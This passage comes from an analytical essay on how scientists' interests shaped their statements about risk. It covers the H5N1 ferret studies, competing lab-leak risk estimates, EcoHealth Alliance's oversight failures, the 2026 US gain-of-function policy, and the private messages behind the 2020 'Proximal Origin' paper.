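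Fouchier had a better argument about the fatality rate. The 60% figure is based only on confirmed cases, most of them people sick enough to reach a hospital. If 360 of 600 confirmed patients died, but doctors had missed nine mild infections for every one they confirmed, the true rate would be 360 in 6,000, or 6%. Nobody knew how many infections doctors had missed. That was also true in November, when Erasmus opened its press release with the 60% figure and did not mention the uncertainty. According to Sandman, Fouchier and many other flu scientists use the figure without qualification when they want to raise concern and criticise it when they want to reduce concern.

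Sandman noticed a similar pattern among scientists on both sides of the dispute, the critics as much as the virologists. Three technical questions kept coming up: whether ferrets are a good guide to human flu, whether many mild H5N1 cases go uncounted, and whether a flu strain that reappeared in 1977 had escaped from a laboratory. The questions are logically unrelated, yet he rarely met an expert whose three answers didn't all match their view on publication. This is one observer's impression and not a count, but it is what motivated belief would look like across a field.

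### The board changes its advice

NSABB had voted unanimously in December 2011 that the journals should leave out key details. After the Washington panel, NIH asked the board to look at revised versions of both papers. The board met on March 29 and 30, 2012, and voted unanimously for full publication of Yoshihiro Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's (NSABB, 2012).

The new description of the virus probably helped reopen the question, but it may not have decided the vote. All seven board members *Science* contacted in early March said that Fouchier's clarifications had not changed their minds. They were worried that a dangerous virus could now spread through the air between mammals, whatever it did to the ferrets. In its final statement, the board gave two other reasons for its decision. The revised papers did not seem to contain anything that would let someone misuse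 the research immediately, and new evidence suggested that knowing about particular mutations could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains in nature.

Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, mentioned further material that the members had considered, including unpublished epidemiological data and security information. Because the members received this material along with the milder account of the virus, nobody can say how much that account contributed to the result. The choice of agenda and speakers may also have mattered. Osterholm complained in a letter to NIH that officials had chosen both to produce the result they got. He was on the losing side, but Fouchier's critics could not have detected that kind of selection from the statements of individual scientists, who may all have been sincere.

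### Two estimates of the chance of a pandemic

The dispute soon moved from one virus to the whole line of research, and scientists on each side put numbers on the risk. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, published theirs in December 2014, two months after the US government had stopped new funding for such experiments. Fouchier published his early in 2015. Both used the same basic chain:

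chance of a pandemic per year = chance that a laboratory worker is infected in a year × chance that the infection then spreads widely

For the first factor, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used American records of accidents with dangerous microbes. These showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at the second-highest level of containment, where much of this work takes place. That is 0.2% a year for each laboratory. For the second factor they took a range of 5% to 60% from mathematical models of how an outbreak begins. The low end is then

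0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001

and the high end is

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

or roughly 1 chance in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 that a laboratory would start a pandemic in any one year. They multiplied this by the number of people a severe flu pandemic might kill and arrived at an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each laboratory-year. "Expected" here means an average. In nearly every year nobody would die, and in a very rare year the toll would be enormous.

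Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that accident records from laboratories in general did not apply to his own. He started from a lower infection rate, then reduced the risk further for each of the extra safeguards at Erasmus, including specially built rooms, experienced staff, vaccination, antiviral drugs and quarantine for anyone exposed. He concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

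Once in 33 billion years is a chance of about 3 in 100 billion each year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is between 3 million and 33 million times higher. The formula shows how easily such a gap arises. If r₁, r₂ and so on stand for the share of the risk that remains after each safeguard, Fouchier's method amounts to

chance per year = starting rate × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × … × chance of wider spread

If each safeguard is assumed to cut the risk tenfold, six or seven of them lower the estimate by a factor of one million or ten million. That accounts for the entire difference, and each assumption can sound reasonable on its own.

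Multiplying in this way is only valid if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose six safeguards each let through 1 accident in 10. If their failures are unrelated, only 1 accident in a million gets past all six. But if a single mistake defeats all six in 1 case out of 100, for example because a worker doesn't know there has been an exposure, then about 1 accident in 100 gets through, 10,000 times as many. These figures are invented, but such mistakes do happen. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that one of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of a mild bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to another federal laboratory. Workers who think a sample is harmless are unlikely to quarantine or take antiviral drugs after being exposed to it.

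The chance that a calculation of this kind is wrong also limits how small an estimate can usefully be. Suppose Fouchier were 99.9% sure of his calculation, and that if it was wrong, the true risk was 0.0001 a year, the bottom of his critics' range. The 0.1% chance of error would add 0.001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 10 million a year, which is thousands of times larger than the risk he calculated. No laboratory has a long enough safety record to rule this out.

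Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has weaknesses. None of the infections in their American records involved a virus, and bacterial infections from spills may be a poor guide to the risk from influenza in a laboratory with stricter precautions. For their range of 5% to 60%, they assume that the virus spreads well among people, but Fouchier's had only been shown to spread among ferrets, and not very efficiently. A laboratory with better precautions than average could have a risk well below 1 in 10,000, but an estimate as low as Fouchier's would be hard to justify.

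Each side's estimate supported what that side already wanted. Lipsitch and Inglesby were arguing for a moratorium, and Fouchier led a laboratory that did the research. Fouchier had more to lose personally, but neither side was hiding anything, because both published their assumptions and anyone could check the arithmetic. If bias affected the results, it did so through which plausible figure each side chose at every step, which is closer to motivated belief than to softening. An official who read only the conclusions would have learned which side each scientist was on, but would have missed the useful information, which was their disagreement over whether the safeguards could fail together.

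### EcoHealth Alliance and the tenfold rule

The US funding pause of October 2014 covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air among mammals. Whether the pause applied to an experiment therefore depended on what scientists expected it to produce. In May 2014, NIH had awarded a five-year grant for research on bat coronaviruses to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that studied how viruses pass from wildlife to people. Some of the work was to take place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

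In 2016 EcoHealth described plans to test hybrid coronaviruses in mice. NIH staff wrote on May 28 that the experiments appeared to fall under the pause, asked for an explanation within 15 days, and held back the next round of money. The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* describes the exchange that followed, based on notes that congressional staff took when NIH let them read the letters.

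Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, replied on June 8. He argued that the hybrids differed a good deal from the SARS virus, that nobody had shown that their parent virus could infect people, and that earlier research suggested they would not be more harmful to animals. He also proposed that EcoHealth would stop the experiment and tell NIH if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent (a one-log difference). NIH accepted the argument in July and later added a very similar rule to the conditions of the grant.

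Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, objected that EcoHealth's whole case for renewing its grant was that viruses like these might cause a pandemic. He asked how EcoHealth could also argue that the government should not regulate them as possible pandemic viruses. His comparison of what one researcher told two audiences is damaging, but the two claims don't quite contradict each other. The pause applied to experiments likely to make a virus worse, and someone could believe that bat coronaviruses are already dangerous and that a hybrid of two of them would be no more dangerous than its parents. Daszak's point that the parent virus had never been shown to infect people is harder to reconcile with the case for the grant. There was also some time between the statements, since EcoHealth applied for the renewal in November 2018.

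Daszak's offer to stop appears to be evidence that he meant what he said. A scientist who expected a hybrid to grow a hundred times better than its parent would be foolish to propose a tenfold limit, unless he also expected to decide whether the virus had crossed it. NIH could see the results only through EcoHealth's reports.

Early in 2018 the researchers in Wuhan found that one hybrid reached levels in mice about 10,000 times as high as its parent. EcoHealth did not stop the work and notify NIH immediately. When NIH raised the matter in October 2021, Daszak answered that EcoHealth had included the experiment in its April 2018 yearly report and nobody at NIH had reacted. He also argued that the measurement did not fall under the rule. The researchers had counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which include copies from particles that can no longer infect anything, and by the sixth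 to eighth day the difference between the viruses had disappeared. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, called this "hairsplitting" and pointed out that every virus's growth eventually levels off.

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Action Referral Memorandum* reports that NIH, which is part of the department, also found a problem with the next year's report. EcoHealth filed that report on August 3, 2021, almost two years late, and it showed what might be another increase of more than tenfold. Daszak insisted that this was the same experiment as in the 2018 report. NIH's experts compared the two and thought it more likely than not that they were different. They asked for the original laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth forwarded the request to Wuhan but never supplied the notebooks.

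EcoHealth told federal auditors that it missed the deadline for its report because NIH's computer system had locked it out. NIH examined the system's logs and found no lockout. In an email of October 1, 2021, Daszak had written instead that EcoHealth had the report ready but assumed it no longer needed to file it after NIH renewed the grant. He therefore gave two different explanations, though they concern a missed deadline and not a hazard.

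NIH was also partly at fault. It mistakenly left the tenfold rule out of the 2017–18 award notice, although HHS held that the rule applied throughout. The wording also changed in 2018. EcoHealth had to report such a result immediately, and further work might need a review, but it was no longer explicitly required to stop. NIH officials also had reasons to accept a calm description, because they had chosen the project and would have had to defend cancelling it.

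HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024. EcoHealth dismissed Daszak on January 6, 2025, and promised to give up all research on recombinant viruses, but the HHS official in charge judged that the changes had come too late to be credible. Later that month HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funds for five years. Republican and Democratic staff on the House committee that investigated the pandemic made many of the same criticisms of EcoHealth, so these are hard to dismiss as partisan. The Democrats concluded that EcoHealth had not monitored the growth of the viruses properly and may have misled the government about its work, though it had not caused the pandemic.

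HHS based the decision on late and missing reports, inaccurate statements from 2021 onward, and the failure to obtain the notebooks. It did not find that Daszak's 2016 letter was insincere, and there is no known private message in which he called the hybrids more dangerous than he had told NIH. The case is stronger evidence about NIH's oversight than about Daszak. NIH let him argue that a rule did not apply, write the test for whether he was right, and report the result himself.

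### The dispute over Ralph Baric

Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, worked with the Wuhan institute on a study of a hybrid bat coronavirus, published in 2015. The question is whether he did work on it that the pause should have stopped. Staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee interviewed him for several hours in April 2026. According to the summary at the front of the committee's *Transcribed Interview of Dr. Ralph Baric* (2026), he acknowledged that 90% of the research had been complete when the pause began, which implies that some of it came later. The staff of the committee's chairman, Senator Rand Paul, wrote the summary, and Paul has long accused virologists and NIH of hiding such work.

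Baric and his co-authors disclosed the overlap in the 2015 paper. They wrote that they had begun the experiments before the pause, that NIH had reviewed the manuscript, and that it had approved their request to continue. They also warned that review panels might consider similar studies too risky to pursue, which someone trying to keep regulators away would be unlikely to write. According to the summary, Baric said in 2026 that NIH officials could not find the records of their review when he met them in February 2020, so outsiders can't easily check what NIH knew when it approved the request.

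In the interview Baric also used the disputed term freely. The Pentagon's research agency had once invited proposals to find out what allows a virus to jump between species, and Baric said the only way to answer was with "a gain-of-function experiment". In its broad sense the phrase also covers many harmless experiments, though opponents can treat his use of it as a confession. NIH officials who denied funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan were using a much narrower definition, taken from federal policy, so both sides could make true statements that seemed to contradict each other. A member of the public who heard only the denial would probably have concluded that no one in Wuhan had altered a virus with NIH money, which was false.

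Committee staff asked Baric about funding from the US Agency for International Development that he and his colleagues had not acknowledged in the 2015 paper until 2020. Daszak had called for the acknowledgement in an email on November 7, 2015, and Zhengli Shi, Baric's collaborator at the Wuhan institute, had asked Baric to add it. Baric denied meaning to hide the funding and said he did not know why he would have had any interest in doing so.

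By May 2026, HHS was reportedly considering whether to restrict Baric's access to federal research money. The reports drew an objection from the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the main American professional body in the field. ASM (2026) called debarment an extreme step that requires clear evidence of significant wrongdoing. It asked for an investigation free of political influence and for the publication of any findings and the reasons for them. ASM represents many people who depend on the same grants, so its objection was predictable, but the investigation and disclosure it requested would also help Baric's critics if they are right.

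*NIH Has Removed World's "Foremost Coronavirus Biologist" from All Grants*, an article in The Disinformation Chronicle, a newsletter hostile to Baric, reported that NIH had taken him off his grants and that the university had placed him on leave. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, has since reported that he is retiring. Neither the loss of grants nor the leave is a finding that he misdescribed an experiment. He is known for strict safety measures in his laboratory and has called for global standards, which suggests he doesn't play down every danger.

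### What the 2026 policy bans

The policy that the U.S. Government dated July 20, 2026, and released eight days later replaced the wording over which EcoHealth and NIH had negotiated. An experiment counts as "dangerous" gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. The first is that it aims at, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- a microbe or toxin that does more harm
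- one that defeats immunity or a vaccine
- one that resists treatment or escapes detection
- one that survives or spreads better
- one that infects new hosts or new parts of the body
- people, animals or plants that are more susceptible to it
- the return of an eradicated or extinct agent

The second condition is that the result could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that hospitals can't handle. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets both conditions.

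A researcher's intentions no longer decide whether an experiment meets the first condition. An experiment meant only to learn where a virus came from still meets it if there is a substantial risk that the work will make the virus more dangerous. The policy also applies to any microbe, while the 2014 pause named three kinds of virus. Fouchier's ferret study would plainly meet the first condition, because its purpose was to find out whether bird flu could spread in a new way. He could contest only the second condition, and his remarks in Washington about how few people would fall severely ill show how he might have argued.

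A middle category, "potential" dangerous research, can still receive funding if an independent review body first concludes that it does not meet the full definition. The body should normally answer within 90 days. An experiment belongs in this category if experts in the subject would expect one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood", rather than call it technically possible but highly unlikely.

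According to HHS, Daszak told NIH in 2016 that the hybrids were highly unlikely to have any pathogenic potential. An applicant could use the same judgement today to keep a project out of the middle category. Reviewers now have a basis for overruling the applicant, because the test is what experts in general would expect. But the policy puts no number on "non-trivial", and if most experts on a family of viruses also work on it, they may share the applicant's bias.

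The penalties are the larger change. Each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the written declarations in which applicants deny that their project is dangerous or potentially dangerous. A researcher who files a false declaration, and possibly the employer, can lose up to five years of federal funding. A researcher who finds that ongoing work may have become dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

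A virologist deciding whether to declare a project faces a wait of about three months after an honest declaration, or up to 60 months without funding if someone discovers a false denial. On those figures alone, a false denial is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 3 in 60, or 5%. The chance would be exactly 5% if the review body audited a quarter of the declarations and caught one in five of the false ones it audited. Denial becomes more tempting if an honest declaration might end the project altogether. But the penalties also cover researchers who fail to recognise that their work has become dangerous, so the virologist can't rely on an honest mistake as a defence.

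Like EcoHealth's tenfold limit, the rule has the side effect of giving researchers a reason not to make measurements that could shut down their projects. A researcher who never compares the growth of an altered virus with that of its parent will have nothing alarming to report, and an auditor who reads only the application will not see that the comparison is missing.

Under the earlier rules, outsiders could also learn little about how the government made such judgements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended in *High Risk Research* (2026) that HHS tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of such research. Under the new policy, the review body must publish a yearly account of its recommendations, though it can leave out security matters and confidential business information.

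In public, scientists have mostly objected to the policy's vague wording and its effect on preparations for outbreaks. Cobb (2026) summarized the policy for a federation of American biology societies in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, taking no position and advising researchers to read the full text. Researchers will describe the danger of their own experiments in their applications, which the public does not normally see.

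## Publishing more certainty than one holds: the 2020 paper on the origin of SARS-CoV-2

On March 17, 2020, *Nature Medicine* published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2", a paper by five scientists who study viruses. They wrote that they did "not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". On February 1, the lead author, Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research, had privately told two of the others that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely to have happened".

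Those two were Andrew Rambaut of the University of Edinburgh and Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney. Robert Garry of Tulane University joined their discussion the next day. The fifth author, Ian Lipkin of Columbia University, has since distanced himself from the group, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Visual timeline*. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group that sues for public records and has criticized the authors.

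A statement about where a virus came from is also a statement about risk if a laboratory is one of the possible sources. By mid-June 2020, covid had killed more than 400,000 people. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that research had started the pandemic would have attributed an expected 40,000 of those deaths to research. Officials who read that no laboratory scenario was plausible could put the expected number close to zero.

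### Two features of the genome

The virus's genome had two features that worried Andersen. The part of the spike protein that grips human cells, called the receptor-binding domain, seemed unusually well fitted to them. The spike also had a furin cleavage site, where a human enzyme can cut the protein, helping the virus enter a cell. An insertion of 12 genetic letters had created the site, and none of the virus's known close relatives had one.

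An engineer could have added these features. A laboratory could also have grown a natural virus repeatedly in cells or animals, a practice called passage, until it adapted and infected a worker. Or the virus could have evolved in an animal and spread to people with no laboratory involved.

Andersen raised the matter on January 31 with Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded Ron Fouchier's ferret experiment and EcoHealth's work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Andersen wrote that he and three colleagues found the genome inconsistent with what evolutionary theory would predict, but that further analysis might change their opinions. Fauci told him to report the concern to the FBI and to MI5, Britain's security service, according to a list of documents from Rand Paul's Senate office (2026). On February 1 Jeremy Farrar, who then ran the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, held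 a conference call for about a dozen people. They included Fauci, Fouchier, NIH director Francis Collins and Christian Drosten, a German coronavirus specialist.

### The messages of February 2020

Andersen, Rambaut and Holmes talked during and after the call in a private Slack channel first named "project-wuhan_engineering". U.S. Right to Know has posted the messages. On February 1, Holmes wrote that the features were "exactly what was expected by engineering". The next morning, Andersen called accidental escape "highly likely" and "not some fringe theory". Two hours later, he wrote that escape and natural selection deserved equal weight to begin with, and that the furin site moved him "slightly more towards accidental release".

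The group soon dropped the idea that the virus had been engineered. On February 5 Garry called that scenario "already dead", but he and Andersen still leaned towards passage in cell culture. On February 8 Andersen argued against publishing yet, because a paper that left the question open could backfire. He hoped for "strong conclusive statements" later, but wrote, "I don't think we are there yet". Eight days later the group posted a draft online, and on February 17 they submitted it to *Nature*. *Nature* rejected it, and *Nature Medicine* later accepted it.

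In the published paper, they wrote first that the virus "is not a laboratory construct or a purposefully manipulated virus", which is roughly what they had been telling each other since February 5. They also wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario" was plausible, which is a much broader claim. It covers passage, the repeated growth of a virus in cells or animals, and also the simplest accident, in which a worker catches an unaltered virus from a sample. A genome can't rule out that accident, because the virus would look the same whether it first infected someone in a laboratory or elsewhere.

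Andersen knew that the genome could not show how the virus had reached people. On February 6, Donald McNeil, a *New York Times* reporter, asked Andersen and his colleagues whether it could have come from the Wuhan laboratory. He passed on an argument by Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, that it might have come from a cave, a market or a laboratory, and that nobody could tell which. Andersen drafted a reply conceding that there would be "no way" to distinguish these theories from the genome. He wrote to his colleagues that McNeil had "pretty much nailed it", and added, "Let's not tell him". Rambaut had considered replying only that he saw no sign of genetic manipulation, which was true but answered only part of McNeil's question.

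The authors qualified their conclusion by writing, just before the sentence about plausibility, that it was currently impossible to prove or disprove the other theories of the virus's origin. Officials tended to leave that out. Collins wrote on NIH's website that the study "leaves little room to refute a natural origin", and Fauci cited the paper from the White House podium on April 17, as The Nation reported. The journal's chief editor, João Monteiro, shared the paper on the day it came out with the words "Let's put conspiracy theories about the origin of #SARSCoV2 to rest".

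Some of the paper's confidence was added during editing. Farrar asked to change one "unlikely" to "improbable", and The Intercept (2023) reported that Andersen agreed. The two words mean nearly the same thing, so that edit can't have misled many people. The broader claim about plausibility is more important. In *Why Proximal Origins Must be Retracted*, Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and persistent critic of the paper, writes that the authors have said they strengthened this claim after a reviewer's comments. He adds that they believed the change would help get the paper published.

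### Whether new evidence changed their minds

The authors have always said that they learned more between the first messages and publication, and they did receive important data in that time. Chinese scientists had found coronaviruses in pangolins, scaly anteaters that smugglers bring into China. On February 6, Holmes reported that some of these viruses shared most of the key contact points in the receptor-binding domain with SARS-CoV-2. Evolution had already produced one of the two suspicious features without human help.

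The pangolin viruses didn't settle where the furin insertion came from. On February 7 Rambaut had written that a pangolin virus with the insertion "would kill the passaging theory", but that without it, the closer the pangolin virus was to the human one, the likelier passaging would become. The pangolin viruses turned out to lack the insertion, as "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" acknowledged. The paper relied instead on more distant coronaviruses that have such a site, and on a prediction that sugar molecules would sit near it. Garry thought the sugars were "pretty strong evidence" that the virus had evolved under attack from an immune system, which cell cultures lack. In the same message he conceded that passaging in live animals would have the same effect.

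This evidence could reasonably have moved a scientist from leaning towards a laboratory origin to leaning towards a natural one, but it was too thin to make every laboratory scenario implausible by the authors' standards of a few weeks before. The Washington Examiner's *Fauci dismissed lab leak theory even as advisers privately doubted* reports that Andersen kept raising the possibility of a leak with his colleagues after they had submitted the paper. In April 2020, a month after publication, he wrote that he was "still not fully convinced that no culture was involved", according to Public's *Top Scientists Misled Congress About Covid Origins*.

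That message is hard to reconcile with what he told Congress. Andersen and Garry testified on July 11, 2023, at a hearing that the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic had titled *Investigating the Proximal Origin of a Cover-Up*. Andersen said that by the time of the final version "I no longer believed that a 'culturing' scenario was plausible". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can find something implausible without being fully convinced that it is false. But a reader of the paper would not have guessed that any doubt remained.

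### The odds of June 2020

In July 2026 Rand Paul's Senate office released more of the group's messages, covering April 2020 to September 2021. On May 12, 2020, Andersen wrote that he was "starting to worry about cell culture again". On June 11, in a long exchange, he told Holmes and Garry that he saw "some smoking(ish) guns".

He had noticed that the furin site sat exactly where researchers had once inserted one into the original SARS virus. A cattle coronavirus had gained such a site while growing in culture. He wrote that a German group had built a system for making SARS-CoV-2 in less than two weeks, which undercut the paper's argument that manipulation was difficult. The sugars no longer seemed to form the shield predicted in the paper. "Our paper was pretty strong in saying 'there's no way'," he wrote, "but I have less confidence in that statement at this stage".

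Holmes wasn't persuaded. He thought the evidence against a laboratory escape had grown since they wrote the paper, and argued that a furin site that disappears in culture is unlikely to have arisen there. After a video call, Andersen posted a bat symbol and two pairs of numbers, 80/20 for Holmes and 70/30 for himself. Holmes corrected his to "90/10. I think."

In its announcement *Slack Messages Reveal Proximal Origin Authors Privately Doubted the Science*, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee interprets these as odds of 10% to 30% for a laboratory origin. That must be right, given the bat symbol and the conversation before it. The committee is less accurate when it says the paper asserted there was "no way" anyone had manipulated the virus. Those words are Andersen's own loose summary. Pielke writes in *We Just Need to Re-Convince Ourselves It's Coincidence* that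 all four men traded odds, but only Andersen and Holmes gave numbers.

Few people would call a 30% chance implausible, and many wouldn't use the word for a 10% chance either. But the odds are from three months after publication, and Andersen explained the change in the same exchange. He said he had been "highly skewed towards 'natural'" given the data available when they wrote the paper, and that he still believed in a natural origin. Pielke, who argues that the authors never believed what they published, doesn't quote this explanation. It is good evidence for Andersen because he had no public audience to impress.

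The June messages are more damaging for what they show Andersen did after the paper came out. He wrote that he had since told "a ton of scientists (and policy makers)" why the virus was natural. He also thought the paper was wrong to say that laboratories across the world grew bat coronaviruses in culture under modest containment, because he now believed that only the Wuhan institute did so. Neither he nor Holmes suggested telling the journal. If Andersen was sincere in March, the gap between his public and private views opened afterwards, because he let a confident sentence stand after losing some of his confidence in it.

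The group returned to the question in September 2021, after a 2018 grant proposal called DEFUSE leaked. In it, EcoHealth, the Wuhan institute and Ralph Baric's laboratory had asked the Pentagon's research agency to fund work that included putting furin sites into bat coronaviruses, but the agency turned them down. Holmes found it "very striking" that a virus with such a site had then appeared in Wuhan, though he noted there was still no evidence that the institute had ever held SARS-CoV-2.

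Rambaut's remark that "we just need to re-convince ourselves it is coincidence", which gave Pielke his title, sounds as though he had chosen the answer in advance. But a few minutes earlier he had written that if they found anything suspicious it was "better that we say it and then address it", and Andersen wanted to do the analysis whatever it showed. They were less willing to work openly. Rambaut advised the others to "stay off email", or to "carefully curate some emails" for freedom-of-information requests, and Andersen replied "Exactly".

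The origin of the virus is still unproved. Many early cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live mammals, but Gounder (2026) points out in *Fact-check* that those animals were gone before anyone took samples. Nobody has identified an infected animal from the market. The Wuhan institute studied related bat viruses, but nobody has shown that it held SARS-CoV-2 or an immediate ancestor before the outbreak.

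### What they wrote about gain-of-function research

If the authors understated the chance of a laboratory origin to protect research from regulation, their messages should contain some sign of it. They discussed gain-of-function research ("GOF") quite often. The table gives the passages that are relevant to motive. The May 1 passage is in Pielke's article.

| Date | Writer | What he wrote |
|---|---|---|
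| February 1, 2020 | Rambaut | Fouchier "is not going to want it to be a GOF escape" |
| February 2 | Andersen | Fouchier and Drosten are "much too conflicted to think about this issue straight" |
| February 2 | Rambaut | Fouchier already sees him as an "anti-GOF fanatic", though his main concern is that people do such work at the second-highest level of containment |
| February 2 | Andersen | He once thought such experiments really important but is no longer sure; the knowledge may be of no practical use and is "exceptionally dangerous" |
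| February 2 | Garry | An engineered virus might be better news than a natural one, since "at least that can be regulated so it doesn't happen again" |
| February 3 | Garry | A laboratory origin isn't a crackpot idea, given the gain-of-function research known to be under way |
| May 1 | Holmes | The paper did Baric "a MASSIVE favour", and he would be "in the cross-hairs without it" |
| May 23 | Holmes | A plan to catalogue the world's animal viruses would require hundreds of thousands of gain-of-function experiments, "surely" an "unacceptable risk" |
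| June 11 | Andersen | Most scientists he talks to suspect a link to the laboratory, including people who do gain-of-function work themselves |

None of the four worries here that a laboratory origin would bring new rules for his own work. Garry treats regulation as a consolation. Andersen agreed that evening that he would "prefer" a laboratory escape, because other coronaviruses would then be less likely to do the same, and he wanted such experiments confined to the highest level of containment. Rambaut's remark is about Fouchier's motive rather than his own. He and his colleagues mostly studied how viruses evolve and spread, so a ban on making viruses more dangerous would have restricted their work much less than Fouchier's or Baric's.

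Holmes's comment about Baric shows that he and Andersen understood whom the paper had protected. But Holmes made it six weeks after publication, so it isn't evidence of what they intended. Andersen also wasn't close to Baric. Earlier in the same conversation, Andersen complained that Baric had dismissed his first predictions about the virus as "all bullshit".

Of these messages, the exchange of May 23 comes closest to softening a statement about the research itself. It concerned the Global Virome Project, a plan that Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen had already criticised as impractical. Holmes now thought it was dangerous too. Garry said the point needed "to see the light of day". Holmes didn't know how to make it "without encouraging the lab escape crowd", and Andersen answered, "Exactly - that's why I haven't said anything". Holmes said he would think about how to make the point.

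Scientists rarely leave such a plain account of why they kept quiet about a hazard. These two didn't want to help their opponents in the argument over covid's origin, and neither mentioned regulation. But while they stayed silent, a government deciding whether to fund or restrict the project didn't hear their objection, just as if they had been trying to avoid regulation.

Another possibility is that a funder applied pressure. Representative Brad Wenstrup, who chaired the 2023 hearing, pointed out that both witnesses had received federal money. On February 16, 2020, the day the draft went online, Holmes apologised to a colleague for finishing without him because of "pressure from on high". The Intercept notes that NIH's press officers had been asking about the paper's progress, and concludes that NIH was more involved than it claimed. Holmes didn't say who was applying the pressure, and he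 seems to have meant pressure to finish quickly. Andersen told a House committee in 2023 that he thought they had rushed publication.

### Accusing China, and harm to science

The authors were much more explicit about China. On February 2 Rambaut wrote of "the shit show that would happen if anyone serious accused the Chinese" of even an accidental release. He wrote that since there was no evidence of a specifically engineered virus, they should say that nobody could tell natural evolution from escape and that they were "content with ascribing it to natural processes". Andersen called this "a very reasonable conclusion". He wrote that he hated it when politics entered science, but that they should be sensitive to the circumstances.

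Rambaut later told *The New York Times* that he had only meant "Don't go accusing people of things if there is no evidence". That principle is sound, and he was right that the genome contained no proof of a laboratory origin. But he and his co-authors could have avoided accusing anyone by saying that they didn't know. Rambaut proposed naming nature as the cause while admitting in the same sentence that the data couldn't distinguish a natural origin from an escape. His message is therefore direct evidence of a diplomatic motive for a calmer statement, at least for him and for Andersen, who agreed less than three hours after calling an escape highly likely.

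They also worried about looking foolish. Cranks were already claiming that the virus contained pieces of HIV or was a weapon. When Andersen finished a summary for Farrar on February 4, Holmes praised it as "completely neutral scientifically" and approved of leaving out "all the other anomalies", which would "make us look like loons". Two days later, expecting a public row, Holmes said he had sent Farrar a "toned down version". Marion Koopmans, who worked with Fouchier at Erasmus, advised against mentioning a laboratory escape in the document, in case readers concluded that the scientists had believed in it. Garry objected that silence "looks like a cover-up", and "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" did discuss the possibility when it was published.

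Fouchier gave the reason that comes closest to protecting a field. After the call, he wrote to the group that further debate about such accusations would distract top researchers and do "unnecessary harm to science in general and science in China in particular". Collins wrote the same day of "great potential harm to science and international harmony" if conspiracy theories took over. Neither man mentioned regulation. A concern about regulation is easy to suspect in Fouchier's case, because his own experiments had led to the restrictions of 2012 and 2013 and his colleagues had predicted his reaction.

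Yet Fouchier is not known to have said one thing in private and another in public on this question. He told the other experts in confidence that a laboratory origin was highly unlikely, and argued the point in detail. If his interests affected what he said, they did so by shaping what he believed. Andersen accused him of this but, on rereading his comments on February 2, found that he agreed with "pretty much everything". They differed over how much proof a laboratory origin needed. On February 8 Fouchier argued that, as far as he knew, no laboratory had been passaging a virus close enough to SARS-CoV-2. Andersen told the others that such work was "specifically being done in Wuhan".

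### The letter in *The Lancet*

Baric and Peter Daszak of EcoHealth had more at stake than any of the five authors. They were meanwhile discussing another public statement, a letter Daszak was organising for the medical journal *The Lancet*. Its signatories would "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin".

On February 6, 2020, Daszak wrote to Baric that he and Linfa Wang, a virologist in Singapore, thought the three of them should not sign the letter, so that it would have "some distance from us". He promised to publish it so that nothing would "link it back to our collaboration" and the signatories would seem independent. Baric agreed, writing, "Otherwise it looks self-serving and we lose impact". The emails are in U.S. Right to Know's *Ralph Baric warned COVID statement could be used for ‘nefarious purposes’*. Daszak changed his mind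 and was one of the 27 signatories when the letter appeared on February 19, but Baric and Wang did not sign.

The signatories declared no competing interests, although one of them, Daszak, had organised the letter and ran an organisation that a laboratory origin could ruin. Readers took the letter as the judgement of 27 disinterested experts until June 2021, when *The Lancet* published an addendum in which Daszak described his work in China at length.

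In these emails, Daszak and Baric were arranging who would appear to be behind the letter. They may have believed every word of it, but the emails show that both men knew their interests would make readers discount it and tried to hide those interests. Daszak's motive was at least partly to protect their joint research. He didn't mention regulation, but his grants depended on officials who could stop the work, so his wish to protect the research is hard to separate from a wish to avoid regulation.

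Baric's position was less simple. On January 28 he gave advisers to US intelligence agencies a presentation that included a section on accidental release from the Wuhan institute, though a CIA officer has testified that Baric left that possibility out of a revised version two days later. On February 6 he told the advisers that he had received "a few concerning, if not threatening, emails". Such emails are a reason unrelated to funding for keeping one's name off a letter. In May 2021 he signed a letter in *Science* calling for a proper investigation of both possible origins.

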